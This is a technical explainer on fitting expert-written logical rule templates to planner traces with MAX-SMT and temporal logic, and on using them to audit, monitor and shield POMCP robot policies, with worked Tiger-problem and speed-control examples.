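# Expert-written rule templates for checking and constraining learned policies

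## Policies, traces and rules with free parameters

A rule template is a logical formula that describes how a decision-making system should behave. An expert writes the formula's structure and leaves one or more numbers to be set from data. Researchers use these templates for systems whose decisions are hard to work out by reading the program, such as robots that plan under uncertainty, controllers for medical devices, and software agents that run on language models. The completed rule can be used to check what a system did or to prevent it from doing certain things.

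An expert might write a rule that a mobile robot should drive fast only if the probability that its path is clear is at least x. The expert has chosen the action, the quantity it depends on and the direction of the dependence (a higher probability favours speed), but usually can't supply x. The right value depends on how harmful a collision would be, how good the sensors are and how much time the robot loses by going slowly, and few people can turn all that into a number in their heads. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) give an example with a robot of this kind in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their expert expects the robot to move fast when it is highly confident that the path is uncluttered, and guesses that "highly" means above 90%. An analysis of the robot's recorded behaviour gives a threshold of 93.4%.

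The unspecified number x is a free parameter, and the rule with x set to 0.934 is a fitted rule. The value 0.934 describes how the robot behaved. Recordings of the robot's own choices can't establish whether 0.934 is also a safe limit.

### Deciding without seeing the state

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and how cluttered each stretch of its path is. A policy is a function, learned or computed by planning, that picks an action based on what the agent (the robot or program that acts) knows. If the agent can see the state, the problem is a Markov decision process, and the policy maps states to actions. The robot can't see the clutter ahead, so it uses noisy sensor readings to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it cannot observe directly. In the problem Mazzi and colleagues study, the path has eight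 segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, so the belief assigns a probability to each of 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

As a smaller example, suppose the path is equally likely to be clear or cluttered at the start, and the sensor reports "no obstacle" 80% of the time on a clear path and 30% of the time on a cluttered one. By Bayes' theorem, one such report raises the probability of a clear path from 0.50 to 0.73. A second, independent report raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. The robot therefore speeds up after the second report if x is 0.85, and after the third if x is 0.93.

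The general name for this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- an observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading;
- a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

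A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, and the agent's goal is to maximise its expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. Computing the best policy exactly is feasible only for small problems.

Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP) gets around this by never computing the whole policy. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced the algorithm, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. It works out one action at a time, for the belief that the agent holds at that moment:

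1. The planner stores the belief as a collection of sample states, called particles. If 900 of 1,000 particles have a clear path, the probability of a clear path is 0.9. The planner draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. From there it plays out a possible future in a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The planner needs only these samples, so nobody has to write out the probabilities behind them.
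3. A search tree keeps track of the histories (sequences of actions and observations) that the simulations have visited. Within the tree, after history h, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c·√(log N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average return so far after taking a, and N counts visits. The second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much that matters. Where the tree ends, the planner adds one new node and finishes the simulation with a crude policy, such as random actions.
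4. After each simulation the planner updates the averages. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.
5. A real observation arrives. The planner feeds particles and the action just taken into the simulator, keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one, and throws away the branches of the tree that no longer apply.

Silver and Veness prove that with a correct belief and a suitable c, the values in the tree converge to the optimal ones as simulations accumulate. A real robot has to stop simulating long before the values converge. Mazzi and colleagues point out that simulations with a limited number of particles sometimes misjudge the risk of an action, and a c that is too low makes the planner settle on an action before it has tried the others enough.

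These mistakes are hard to find because POMCP leaves no policy to inspect. It computes an action for each belief the agent actually meets and then discards most of the search. There is no table or formula in which an engineer could look up what the robot would do at a probability of 0.6. (A neural-network policy does exist in full, as a file of weights, but the weights are hardly easier to read.)

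An engineer can get a trace, which is a recorded sequence of situations (states or beliefs) and the actions the policy took in them. For POMCP, each step of a trace holds a belief, an action and the observation that followed. Usage of the term varies a little, and Mazzi and colleagues record 100 runs of their robot and call the whole batch a trace.

### Fitting x to a trace

Each step of a trace constrains x. If the robot drove fast when the probability of a clear path was 0.95, the rule holds at that step only if x ≤ 0.95. A logic solver can then search for x using the constraints from all the steps.

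Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true. The formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements from a theory, such as arithmetic on real numbers. For example, "x ≥ 0.90 and x ≤ 0.95" is satisfiable, but no value of x satisfies "x ≥ 0.90 and x ≤ 0.60".

Plain SMT is too strict for fitting rules, because a complicated policy will almost always break a short rule somewhere, and the solver then reports only that no x exists. MAX-SMT relaxes this by separating hard clauses, which a solution must satisfy, from soft clauses, which it satisfies as far as possible. Bjørner and Phan's *νZ* (2014), which describes the optimisation features of Microsoft's solver Z3, defines the problem as follows. Given a formula F₀ and weighted formulas F₁ to Fₙ, find the subset of F₁ to Fₙ with the greatest total weight that can be true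 together with F₀. If all weights are equal, this means breaking as few soft clauses as possible.

Here is a case with three clauses:

- hard: x ≥ 0.90 (the expert insists on at least this much confidence)
- soft: x ≤ 0.95 (the robot drove fast at 0.95)
- soft: x ≤ 0.60 (the robot drove fast at 0.60)

The hard clause and the last soft clause cannot both hold, so the solver leaves the soft one unsatisfied. Any x from 0.90 to 0.95 is a solution that breaks only this clause, which identifies the step worth inspecting. Without the hard clause, x = 0.60 would satisfy everything, and the rule would include a reckless decision. The expert's lower bound can therefore be rough and still protect the fit against errors in the data.

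Mazzi and colleagues treat their rules as running in both directions, so the robot should drive fast when the probability is at least x and not otherwise. Steps at which the robot went slowly can therefore narrow the range from 0.90 to 0.95. If it went slowly at 0.92, the trace adds the soft clause x > 0.92, and x must lie between 0.92 and 0.95. A further step of their fitting algorithm picks one value from such a range. If the rule's "only if" were read literally, slow steps would not constrain x, and without a hard clause x = 0 would fit every possible trace.

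A MAX-SMT problem has no solution only when its hard clauses contradict each other. An expert therefore gets no rule if their hard requirements conflict, but still gets one, with exceptions, if the trace is inconsistent.

### Rules about time

The speed rule applies to a single moment, but many safety rules cover a stretch of time, such as a rule that a voltage must settle soon after a disturbance. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to express such rules. STL is a formal language for describing signals, which are measured quantities that change over time. In this literature, a trace is a recording of such signals. The smallest STL statements compare a quantity with a constant, as in "distance > 0.5". "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always",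 written G[a,b], requires a statement to hold at every moment between a and b time units from now. "Eventually", written F[a,b], requires it to hold at at least one moment in that window.

The operators can be nested. For example, one requirement in Maler and Ničković's overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, is that within 600 time units of a trigger, the absolute value of a signal x drops below 1 and stays there for at least 300 units. The part after the trigger is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1), where F[0,600] means "at some moment in the next 600 units" and G[0,300] means "throughout the 300 units from that moment".

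An STL formula is either true or false of a signal, but it also has a numerical robustness value, which Donzé and Maler (2010) worked out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. This value measures how far the signal is from breaking the formula. A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value gives the size of the violation. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) sets out the rules for computing it. The value of a comparison with a constant is its margin. "Always" takes the minimum over the window, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

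Suppose a robot measures its distance to the nearest obstacle four times:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (m) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Margin for "distance > 0.5" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Margin for "distance > 1.0" | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

"Always distance > 0.5" has robustness 0.1, the smallest margin in its row, so the robot kept the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. "Eventually distance > 1.0" has robustness 0.2, the largest margin in its row. If the third distance had been 0.4, the first formula's robustness would have been −0.1. It would have been the same if the robot had stayed at 0.4 for an hour, because the minimum depends only on the worst moment. Robustness also depends on units, because "and" takes the smaller of two margins even when one is in metres and the other in degrees.

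Parametric STL leaves thresholds and time bounds in a formula as free parameters. In *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) ask which parameter values make such a formula true of a given set of traces. They call the set of these values the validity domain. For "always distance > p" and the four readings above, the validity domain is every p below 0.6.

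The next step is to choose a value within the domain. Because the traces contain no examples of forbidden behaviour, Asarin and colleagues find it natural to look for the tightest formula, here with p just under 0.6. They also acknowledge an argument for choosing a value well inside the domain, such as 0.4, which the recorded behaviour satisfies with a comfortable margin. A tight threshold flags small departures from past behaviour, including harmless ones, while a loose one misses some real problems. With several parameters, there is usually no single tightest combination of values. For example, a system may get back under a high threshold quickly and under a low one slowly, and neither description can be tightened without contradicting the traces.

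This kind of fitting has no soft clauses. Every trace must satisfy the formula, so a single run in which the robot came within 10 centimetres of a wall forces p below 0.1. Labels can help. Yifru and Baheri use traces labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones push the threshold in the other direction. Exact calculation is also slow. For a stabilisation formula with three parameters, the exact method of Asarin and colleagues reached its ten-minute limit on a signal of 32 sample points, while their approximate search handled 1,024.

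### Audit, monitor and shield

An audit applies a fitted rule to finished traces and lists the steps that break it, without changing the policy. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, audit a robot with a fitted rule that permits full speed when the current segment is clear with probability at least 0.945 or heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.07. The first condition is redundant, because whenever "clear" has probability at least 0.945, "heavily obstructed" has at most 0.055. In their example, the audit flags step 4 of run 2, where the robot went at full speed although its belief was 0.38 clear, 0.31 lightly obstructed and 0.31 heavily obstructed. A person then has to judge whether the planner made a mistake or the rule is too crude. The method counts an action as an unexpected decision only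 if it violates the fitted rule by more than a set distance, so that person does not have to review near misses.

A monitor works while the system runs, and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule or is about to. Robustness suits this well because a value falling towards zero is already a warning. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that computes robustness for robots and other machines during operation. A running monitor has only the signal so far. Ten time units into a window of 600, a formula with "eventually" may have no verdict yet, so the monitor has to use an estimate or wait. A person or another program decides how to respond to an alarm.

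A shield removes or replaces a policy's disallowed actions before they take effect. Mazzi and colleagues built a shield for POMCP that removes the actions the rule forbids under the current belief, and the planner searches among the rest.

A badly fitted x causes different problems in audits, monitors and shields. If x is too high, an audit wastes reviewers' time and a monitor produces false alarms, which people learn to ignore. A shield with the same x makes the robot move slowly along a clear path, and where mistakes are more dangerous, it could block the only action that would prevent an accident. If x is too low, all three miss risky decisions. A shield that enforces a fitted rule can at best ensure that the system obeys the rule. Showing that obeying it keeps the system safe requires a model of the environment and a proof, which only some shields have.

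## Auditing a planner on the Tiger problem

The Tiger problem, a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, is small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly. An audit's list of suspicious decisions can therefore be checked against the right answers, which nobody has for most problems. Mazzi and colleagues used the Tiger problem in 2021 as the main test of XPOMCP ("explainable POMCP"), their method for fitting rule templates to a planner's traces. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) describes the formal language they later added for writing the templates.

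### The puzzle

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides a treasure, and the other hides a tiger. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of +10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger roar from the correct side 85% of the time. At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the treasure.

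If the agent hears a roar from the right, the probability that the treasure is on the left rises from 0.50 to 0.85. A second roar from the right raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second roar comes from the left instead, the probability returns to 0.50. The belief therefore depends only on how many more roars the agent has heard from one side than from the other.

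If a door hides the treasure with probability p, opening it has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p):

| Extra roars from the other side | Probability of treasure (p) | Expected reward of opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Opening a door has a positive expected reward only when p is above 100/110, or about 0.91, so one roar is too little evidence and two are enough. *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*, Mazzi's doctoral thesis (2022), gives the full model. After the agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again and the game can go on, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. After two roars, when p is about 0.97, opening is worth about 25.1 (the 6.7 plus the discounted value of later rounds) and listening again is worth about 24.4.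 The best policy is therefore to open a door as soon as the agent has heard two more roars from one side than from the other.

### The expert's template

An expert who hasn't done this calculation still knows what a sensible policy looks like. It listens while it is unsure and opens a door once it is confident enough. The template for Tiger expresses this with four free parameters:

- listen if and only if p_right ≤ x₁ and p_left ≤ x₂
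- open the right door if and only if p_right ≥ x₃
- open the left door if and only if p_left ≥ x₄
- where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9

Here p_left is the probability that the treasure is behind the left door. (Some passages in the papers define it as the probability of the tiger, which would make the agent open the wrong door.)

The last line contains the hard clauses. The two equalities express the expert's knowledge that the doors are interchangeable, which leaves only two numbers to fit and lets evidence from one door count for the other. The requirement x₃ > 0.9 rules out opening a door on less than 90% confidence. That bound is sensible but rough, since opening at exactly 0.9 has an expected reward of −1, the same as the reward for listening once.

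The template language of Mazzi and colleagues builds on SMT-LIB, the standard input format for SMT solvers. A template starts with a header that lists the possible actions, the type of the belief, and any extra information in the trace, such as a robot's position. Then come the free parameters. Declaring one as a probability restricts it to values between 0 and 1. The expert can also define functions, for example one that adds up the probability of all states in which the current stretch of path is clear. Each rule then connects an action to a formula with one of three arrows:

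- action ⇒ formula: the agent takes the action only when the formula holds
- action ⇐ formula: the agent must take the action whenever the formula holds
- action ⇔ formula: both of these

All three Tiger rules use the two-way arrow. Mazzi needs a one-way arrow for Rocksample, another standard problem, in which a robot crosses a grid of rocks and uses a noisy sensor to check which ones are valuable. Often several checks would be reasonable at the same moment, but the robot can do only one, and a two-way rule would count the others as violations. His template therefore states only that when the robot checks a rock, the rock's distance and its probability of being valuable each lie within some interval. With the largest number of simulations he tried, the distance interval was 0 to 12.7 cells, on a grid where no two cells are more than about 14.1 apart, so distance evidently has little effect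 on whether the planner checks a rock.

That answer is useful, but a one-way rule with no hard limit on its intervals fits any trace, so it can't be used to find mistakes. Mazzi reports no unexpected decisions for this rule.

### From decisions to thresholds

XPOMCP fits the template to a trace in five steps:

1. For every decision in the trace, and for each of the three rules, the program makes a copy of the rule's formula and fills in the probabilities that the agent held at that moment. Each copy is a clause about the free parameters.
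2. If the agent took a different action from the one the rule is about, the program negates the clause, because the formula should have been false.
3. The program joins each clause by "or" to a dummy literal, a true-or-false variable with no other role. The solver can satisfy any clause by setting its dummy literal to true, but each time it does so it pays a cost of 1.
4. The solver looks for parameter values that satisfy the hard clauses at the lowest total cost. This is the MAX-SMT problem, and the dummy literals that end up true mark the violations.
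5. Usually a whole range of values has the same cost. The solver leaves the dummy literals as they are and moves the parameters as close as it can to the probabilities in the trace.

Here is what the clauses look like for three decisions, after replacing x₂ by x₁. The probability is that of treasure on the left.

| Decision | Clause from the "listen" rule | Clause from the "open left" rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
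| Listens at 0.50 | x₁ ≥ 0.50 | x₄ > 0.50 |
| Opens left at 0.97 | x₁ < 0.97 | x₄ ≤ 0.97 |
| Opens left at 0.50 | x₁ < 0.50 | x₄ ≤ 0.50 |

Without the reckless opening at 0.50, the solver could satisfy everything for free, with x₁ anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97 and x₄ anywhere from 0.90 to 0.97. The reckless opening adds a cost of 2. Its clause x₄ ≤ 0.50 contradicts the expert's hard requirement, so the solver has to pay for it. Its clause x₁ < 0.50 contradicts the listen at 0.50, and there the solver sacrifices whichever kind of decision is rarer in the trace. No hard clause protects x₁, so the listening threshold depends on the planner being right more often than wrong. (A trace in which faults dominate can spoil it.)

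MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. These instances are manageable because they have few free parameters and many decisions come from nearly identical beliefs, which lets the solver Z3 discard redundant clauses. Analyzing a Tiger trace of 1,000 runs took 13 to 15 seconds on a laptop. The planner took 158 seconds to generate the trace.

Mazzi and colleagues show the result for one trace from a planner they had deliberately misconfigured. The trace holds 2,659 decisions, which produce 7,977 clauses. The fitted rule is to listen when neither door's probability exceeds 0.847 and to open a door when its probability is at least 0.966.

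The rule gives no instruction for probabilities between 0.847 and 0.966. Mazzi and colleagues explain that the trace contains no beliefs in this gap. This follows from the puzzle's arithmetic, in which a single roar raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.97, but it isn't quite true of the recorded numbers. The planner estimates its belief from a finite set of particles, so the recorded probabilities scatter around those two values, and the paper's supplement lists a listen at 0.8471 and a door opening at 0.860. The misconfigured planner sometimes listened and sometimes opened a door at about 0.85, which is probably why the solver put the listening threshold in the middle of that cluster.

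The opening threshold of 0.966 is also only a rough guide to how sure the planner must be before it opens a door. A threshold of 0.92 would describe its choices just as well, because the agent never holds a belief between 0.92 and 0.96. The value 0.966 comes from the final step of the algorithm, which moves the threshold up to the lower edge of the cluster of beliefs around 0.97.

### Near misses and unexpected decisions

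Of the 2,659 decisions, 1,058 violate the fitted rule. Many are trivial violations, such as listening at a belief of 0.8471, which misses the threshold by 0.0001. XPOMCP separates these from serious violations by measuring the distance between the agent's belief and the nearest belief at which the rule would have allowed the action.

The program draws 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy the rule and computes the distance from the offending belief to each. If the smallest distance is at least τ, a cut-off, the decision counts as unexpected. The measure is the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions P and Q over k states:

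H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² ), for i from 1 to k

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible state in common. Suppose the agent opens a door at a belief of 0.50, as it would without listening at all. The nearest belief at which the rule allows this is 0.966, so P = (0.50, 0.50) and Q = (0.966, 0.034):

H = (1/√2) · √( (0.707 − 0.983)² + (0.707 − 0.184)² ) = (1/√2) · √(0.076 + 0.273) ≈ 0.42

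The cut-off distance for this trace was 0.045, and the opening at 0.50 is far above it. The opening at 0.860 has a distance of 0.14 and is also unexpected, while the listen at 0.8471 has a distance of about 0.0001. The distances of all 1,058 violations cluster near 0 for borderline decisions, around 0.15 for openings after one roar, and around 0.4 for openings after none.

Because of the square roots, the same difference in probability produces a larger distance near 0 and 1. The distance from 0.85 to 0.966 is 0.15, while the distance from 0.50 to 0.616, an equal step in probability, is only 0.08. This suits a problem like Tiger, where the step from 0.85 to 0.966 cuts the risk of meeting the tiger from 15% to 3.4%.

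With this test, XPOMCP labelled 637 of the violations unexpected and dismissed the other 421. A comparison with the exact policy showed that the 637 included every wrong decision and no correct ones.

### Sabotaging the planner

Because a single trace is weak evidence, Mazzi and colleagues generated 50 traces at each of four settings of the planner, with 1,000 runs per trace and at most ten decisions per run. They introduced mistakes by lowering POMCP's exploration constant c, which should match the range of possible rewards. For Tiger that range is 110, the difference between +10 and −100. At the other three settings, 85, 65 and 40, the planner sometimes opens a door when it should have listened. Setting c too low is a realistic mistake because people must set it by hand.

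To label each decision as right or wrong, they computed the exact policy with a method called incremental pruning. At c = 110, the planner made no errors at all. The error rates at the other settings appear in a column headed "% errors" as 0.0004, 0.0203 and 0.2374. These numbers are fractions, so the planner got 0.04%, 2% and 24% of its decisions wrong. (The trace described above came from the c = 40 setting, and 637 out of 2,659 is indeed 24%.)

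The data-only method in the comparison was isolation forest, a widely used algorithm for finding anomalies. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each point from the rest. Unusual points tend to need only a few. Here, each point was a belief together with the action the agent took. The user has to choose the "contamination", the share of points to flag.

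The comparison uses three scores:

- **AUC** (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong decision as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Average precision** summarises how many of the flagged decisions are really wrong as the method flags more and more of them. Guessing gives a score equal to the error rate.
- **F1** applies to one particular cut-off. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged decisions that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong decisions that the method flags).

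These are the averages over the traces, with the time each method needed to analyse one trace:

| c | Wrong decisions | Method | AUC | Average precision | F1 | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 0.04% | XPOMCP | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 14.30 |
| 85 | 0.04% | Isolation forest | 0.964 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| 65 | 2.03% | XPOMCP | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 14.75 |
| 65 | 2.03% | Isolation forest | 0.992 | 0.539 | 0.771 | 0.71 |
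| 40 | 23.74% | XPOMCP | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 12.78 |
| 40 | 23.74% | Isolation forest | 0.675 | 0.333 | 0.437 | 0.64 |

XPOMCP is close to perfect at every setting, but isolation forest is about 20 times faster. The abstract of the 2021 paper reports an improvement in AUC of up to 47%, which comes from the ratio of 0.995 to 0.675 at c = 40. Isolation forest had the better AUC in one outlying trace at c = 85.

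The set-up made a good F1 impossible at c = 85, where isolation forest scored 0.020. Mazzi and colleagues tried 100 contamination values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the best one was 0.01. At that setting isolation forest flags 1% of all decisions, while only 0.04% are wrong. Even if it caught every error, only one flag in 25 would be correct, and F1 would be about 0.08. A contamination of 0.0004 would have been fairer, but it falls between the first two values on the grid. The same grid also lowers the average precision. The AUC of 0.964 suggests that isolation forest ranked most of the errors as highly suspicious.

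Isolation forest does reasonably well at c = 65, reaching an F1 of 0.771. The best contamination was 0.03, which limits F1 to about 0.81. Mazzi and colleagues note that in most of the errors at c = 65, the agent opens a door immediately without listening, which makes them easy to spot.

At c = 40, isolation forest does fail. It assumes that anomalies are rare, but when a quarter of all decisions are wrong, the wrong ones form large clusters. The best contamination was 0.5, the largest value tested. The reported F1 implies that the algorithm flagged half of all decisions and caught about two thirds of the errors, with only a third of its flags correct. Flagging half of the decisions at random would have caught half of the errors, with a quarter of the flags correct. XPOMCP does not depend on errors being rare in this way, because the template already rules out a policy that opens doors at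 0.50.

### What the comparison measures

Isolation forest is unsupervised and has no information that opening a door on weak evidence is dangerous, whereas XPOMCP starts with a template that gives the exact form of the right policy and a lower bound on the key number. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the comparison as a way to quantify the benefit of expert knowledge. The comparison isn't evidence that fitting rules with a logic solver works better than other ways of using the same knowledge.

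The most informative missing comparison is with a rule that has no fitted numbers, such as an expert's "open a door only above 0.9". The agent's beliefs cluster around 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97, so this rule separates the good openings from the bad ones just as the fitted rule does. Fitting the threshold helps with the distance test, because an opening at 0.85 is 0.15 away from the fitted limit of 0.966 but only 0.054 away from a limit of 0.9, barely over the cut-off of 0.045. On Tiger, the expert's template and hard bound therefore account for most of the separation, and the data mainly added some margin.

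Tiger also suits the template unusually well because its best policy is a pair of thresholds. Mazzi acknowledges that a rule that perfectly reproduces the correct policy is hard to achieve in real-world problems.

The F1 scores are best cases for both methods, because Mazzi and colleagues tuned the cut-offs on the test traces. They fitted the rules on 5 traces, then tried 100 values of τ on the 45 test traces and reported the one with the highest F1. They chose the contamination for isolation forest in the same way. The AUC and average precision scores aren't affected, since they don't depend on choosing one cut-off. The tuning probably makes little difference for XPOMCP, because the distances on Tiger fall into such clearly separated groups that a wide range of cut-offs would give nearly the same list. But it requires labels from an exact policy, and an engineer who has the exact policy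 doesn't need the audit. For larger problems Mazzi recommends τ = 0.1 as a rule of thumb, which would also have worked on the Tiger trace above.

### When the rule is wrong

Every serious violation in the Tiger test came from a bug the researchers had deliberately introduced. Mazzi points out that a planner could also violate a rule because it has found a better strategy than the expert had in mind, but says he hasn't found a good way to test this. His thesis does include an example in which some violations come from a flaw in the template.

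The example uses the robot that chooses its speed on a partly obstructed path, on a map with one unusually short stretch. Six of 370 decisions violated Mazzi's template for driving fast. In three of them, the robot drove slowly along the short stretch despite an estimated 88% to 96% probability that the path was clear. The reward depends on distance and speed, so the robot had almost nothing to gain from going fast there. The planner's choice was reasonable, and the template was wrong not to account for the length of the stretch. Mazzi excluded that stretch and added a condition that combines the probabilities of a clear path and a lightly obstructed one, and the number of violations fell to 2.

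He then added a rule for driving slowly, and the number of violations rose to 38. In 35 of these cases, the robot had chosen medium speed where the new rule called for low speed, and in some of them it had assigned a probability of about one third to each of the three possible levels of obstruction. These violations did reveal that the planner takes a moderate risk when it has almost no information about the path. The engineer decides whether that is acceptable, and Mazzi suggests giving the planner more particles if it isn't.

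An expert who revises a template like this risks overfitting. Each extra condition with its own free parameter gives the solver more freedom, so the number of violations tends to fall even if the condition is meaningless. A low count is reassuring only if the expert would have defended the revised rule before seeing the trace.

### Choosing which beliefs to query

The fitted numbers also depend on which situations occur in the trace. In a speed-problem example from the supplement to the 2021 paper, the robot drove fast when its belief assigned probability 0.678 to a clear path, 0.228 to a lightly obstructed one and 0.094 to a heavily obstructed one. This choice has a distance of 0.139 under a rule fitted to 3,500 decisions and counts as unexpected. It has a distance of 0.029 under a rule from the same template fitted to only 350 decisions, and passes. The fitted threshold was 0.714 for the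 smaller trace and 0.838 for the larger one.

Collecting more runs helps, but most repeat situations the trace already covers. *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) proposes a variant called Active XPOMCP that searches for informative situations. It uses a strict version of the fitted rule, with thresholds as close as possible to the beliefs at which the planner took the action, and a loose version, with thresholds as far from those beliefs as possible without adding any violations. If a belief satisfies the loose rule but not the strict one, the trace does not show whether the planner would take the action there.

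The procedure goes as follows:

1. Record a few ordinary runs (usually five) and fit the strict and loose rules.
2. Start a new run in the simulator and let the planner choose its actions as usual.
3. After each action, go through the sensor readings that could come next and work out the belief that each would lead to. If one of those beliefs falls between the strict and loose rules, give the planner that reading. Otherwise use the reading that the simulator produced.
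4. Add the run to the trace and fit both rules again.
5. Stop when the strict and loose values of every free parameter are close enough together (within 0.02 in the speed problem), and return the strict rule.

The program can influence the planner's belief only through the sensor readings, which may be improbable but never impossible, so it examines only beliefs that the robot could hold.

Mazzi and colleagues compared active XPOMCP with the ordinary method on the speed problem, using a template with four free parameters and ten repetitions. They again used an F1 score to measure how well the fitted rule predicted the planner's choices. Active XPOMCP needed 10 runs to match what the ordinary method achieved with 60 or more, and its best F1 was 0.79, against 0.71 for the ordinary method. The two parameters of the combined condition improved most. That condition applies to situations that rarely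 come up in ordinary runs. When they used the rules to block the planner's actions, active XPOMCP reached its best result after 10 runs and the ordinary method after 35.

An F1 of 0.79 still leaves many wrong predictions. In most of them, the rule predicted high speed but the robot drove more slowly. More runs won't fix these errors, because they come from a limit of the template.

Mazzi left Tiger out of these experiments because he considered it too easy for the active variant to offer any advantage. The fitted Tiger rule has a strict opening threshold of 0.966 and a loose one of about 0.90, but no sequence of roars produces a belief between them, so the active variant has nothing to query and the gap is harmless. Even when the two thresholds are close, the planner may misbehave in a situation that the template doesn't mention. Mazzi notes that the stopping test gives no guarantee against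 this.

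## Turning fitted rules into a shield for a mobile robot

Nobody can compute an exact policy for the robot that chooses its speed on a cluttered path, because the clutter can take 6,561 different forms. An audit can still list the robot's suspicious decisions, but there is no exact policy to check them against. Mazzi and colleagues therefore tested each fitted rule by building it into the planner as a shield, running the robot again in simulation, and checking whether it earned more reward.

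### The speed-control task

The eight segments of the robot's path, each with a hidden level of obstruction, are divided into 35 subsegments. For each subsegment, the robot gets one reading ("obstacles" or "no obstacles"), whose probabilities depend on the segment's level of obstruction, and chooses a speed. The reward for crossing a subsegment is its length in metres at slow speed, twice its length at medium speed and three times its length at full speed, and a collision subtracts 100 from the reward.

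The robot never collides at slow speed. At full speed, the chance of a collision in one subsegment is 2.8% if the segment is clear, 11% if it is lightly obstructed and 25% if it is heavily obstructed. If the robot's belief gives these three cases the probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, the risk of driving fast is

risk = 0.028·p₀ + 0.11·p₁ + 0.25·p₂

The expert's template covers only full speed:

- drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂

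For the audit, Mazzi and colleagues again misconfigured the planner by lowering its exploration constant c, this time from the correct value of 103 to 90. They recorded 100 runs (3,500 decisions), from which the solver took 70 seconds to fit the rule "drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011". The robot broke this rule in 33 decisions. Four of these counted as unexpected because the robot's belief was more than 0.1 away from any belief at which the rule allows full speed.

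Here are the six most serious violations. The risks in the last column are not in the article but follow from the formula above.

| Decision | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Distance | Unexpected? | Collision risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
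| 5 | 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no | 5.05% |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.127 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no | 4.8% |

In decisions 1 and 2, the robot drove at full speed with almost no information about the segment. Decision 1 came at the first step of a run. Decisions 3 and 4 were less extreme, since the robot had at least estimated that the path was probably clear.

The distances in this table seem to come from an older analysis. In their 2021 audit paper, Mazzi and colleagues report the same 33 violations, the same four unexpected decisions and the same distances for a different fitted rule, which had p₂ ≤ 0.013 and a third condition that also permitted full speed. The distances match that rule. Under the 2023 rule, decision 5 is at least 0.047 from any allowed belief, so the printed 0.041 can't be right. The same four decisions are still above the cut-off when the distances are recalculated, but the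 total of 33 may come from the older rule.

The 2023 article repeats the audit at other values of c:

| c | Fitted x₁ | Fitted x₂ | Unexpected decisions | Runs with a crash (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 103 (correct) | 0.911 | 0.007 | 2 | 0 |
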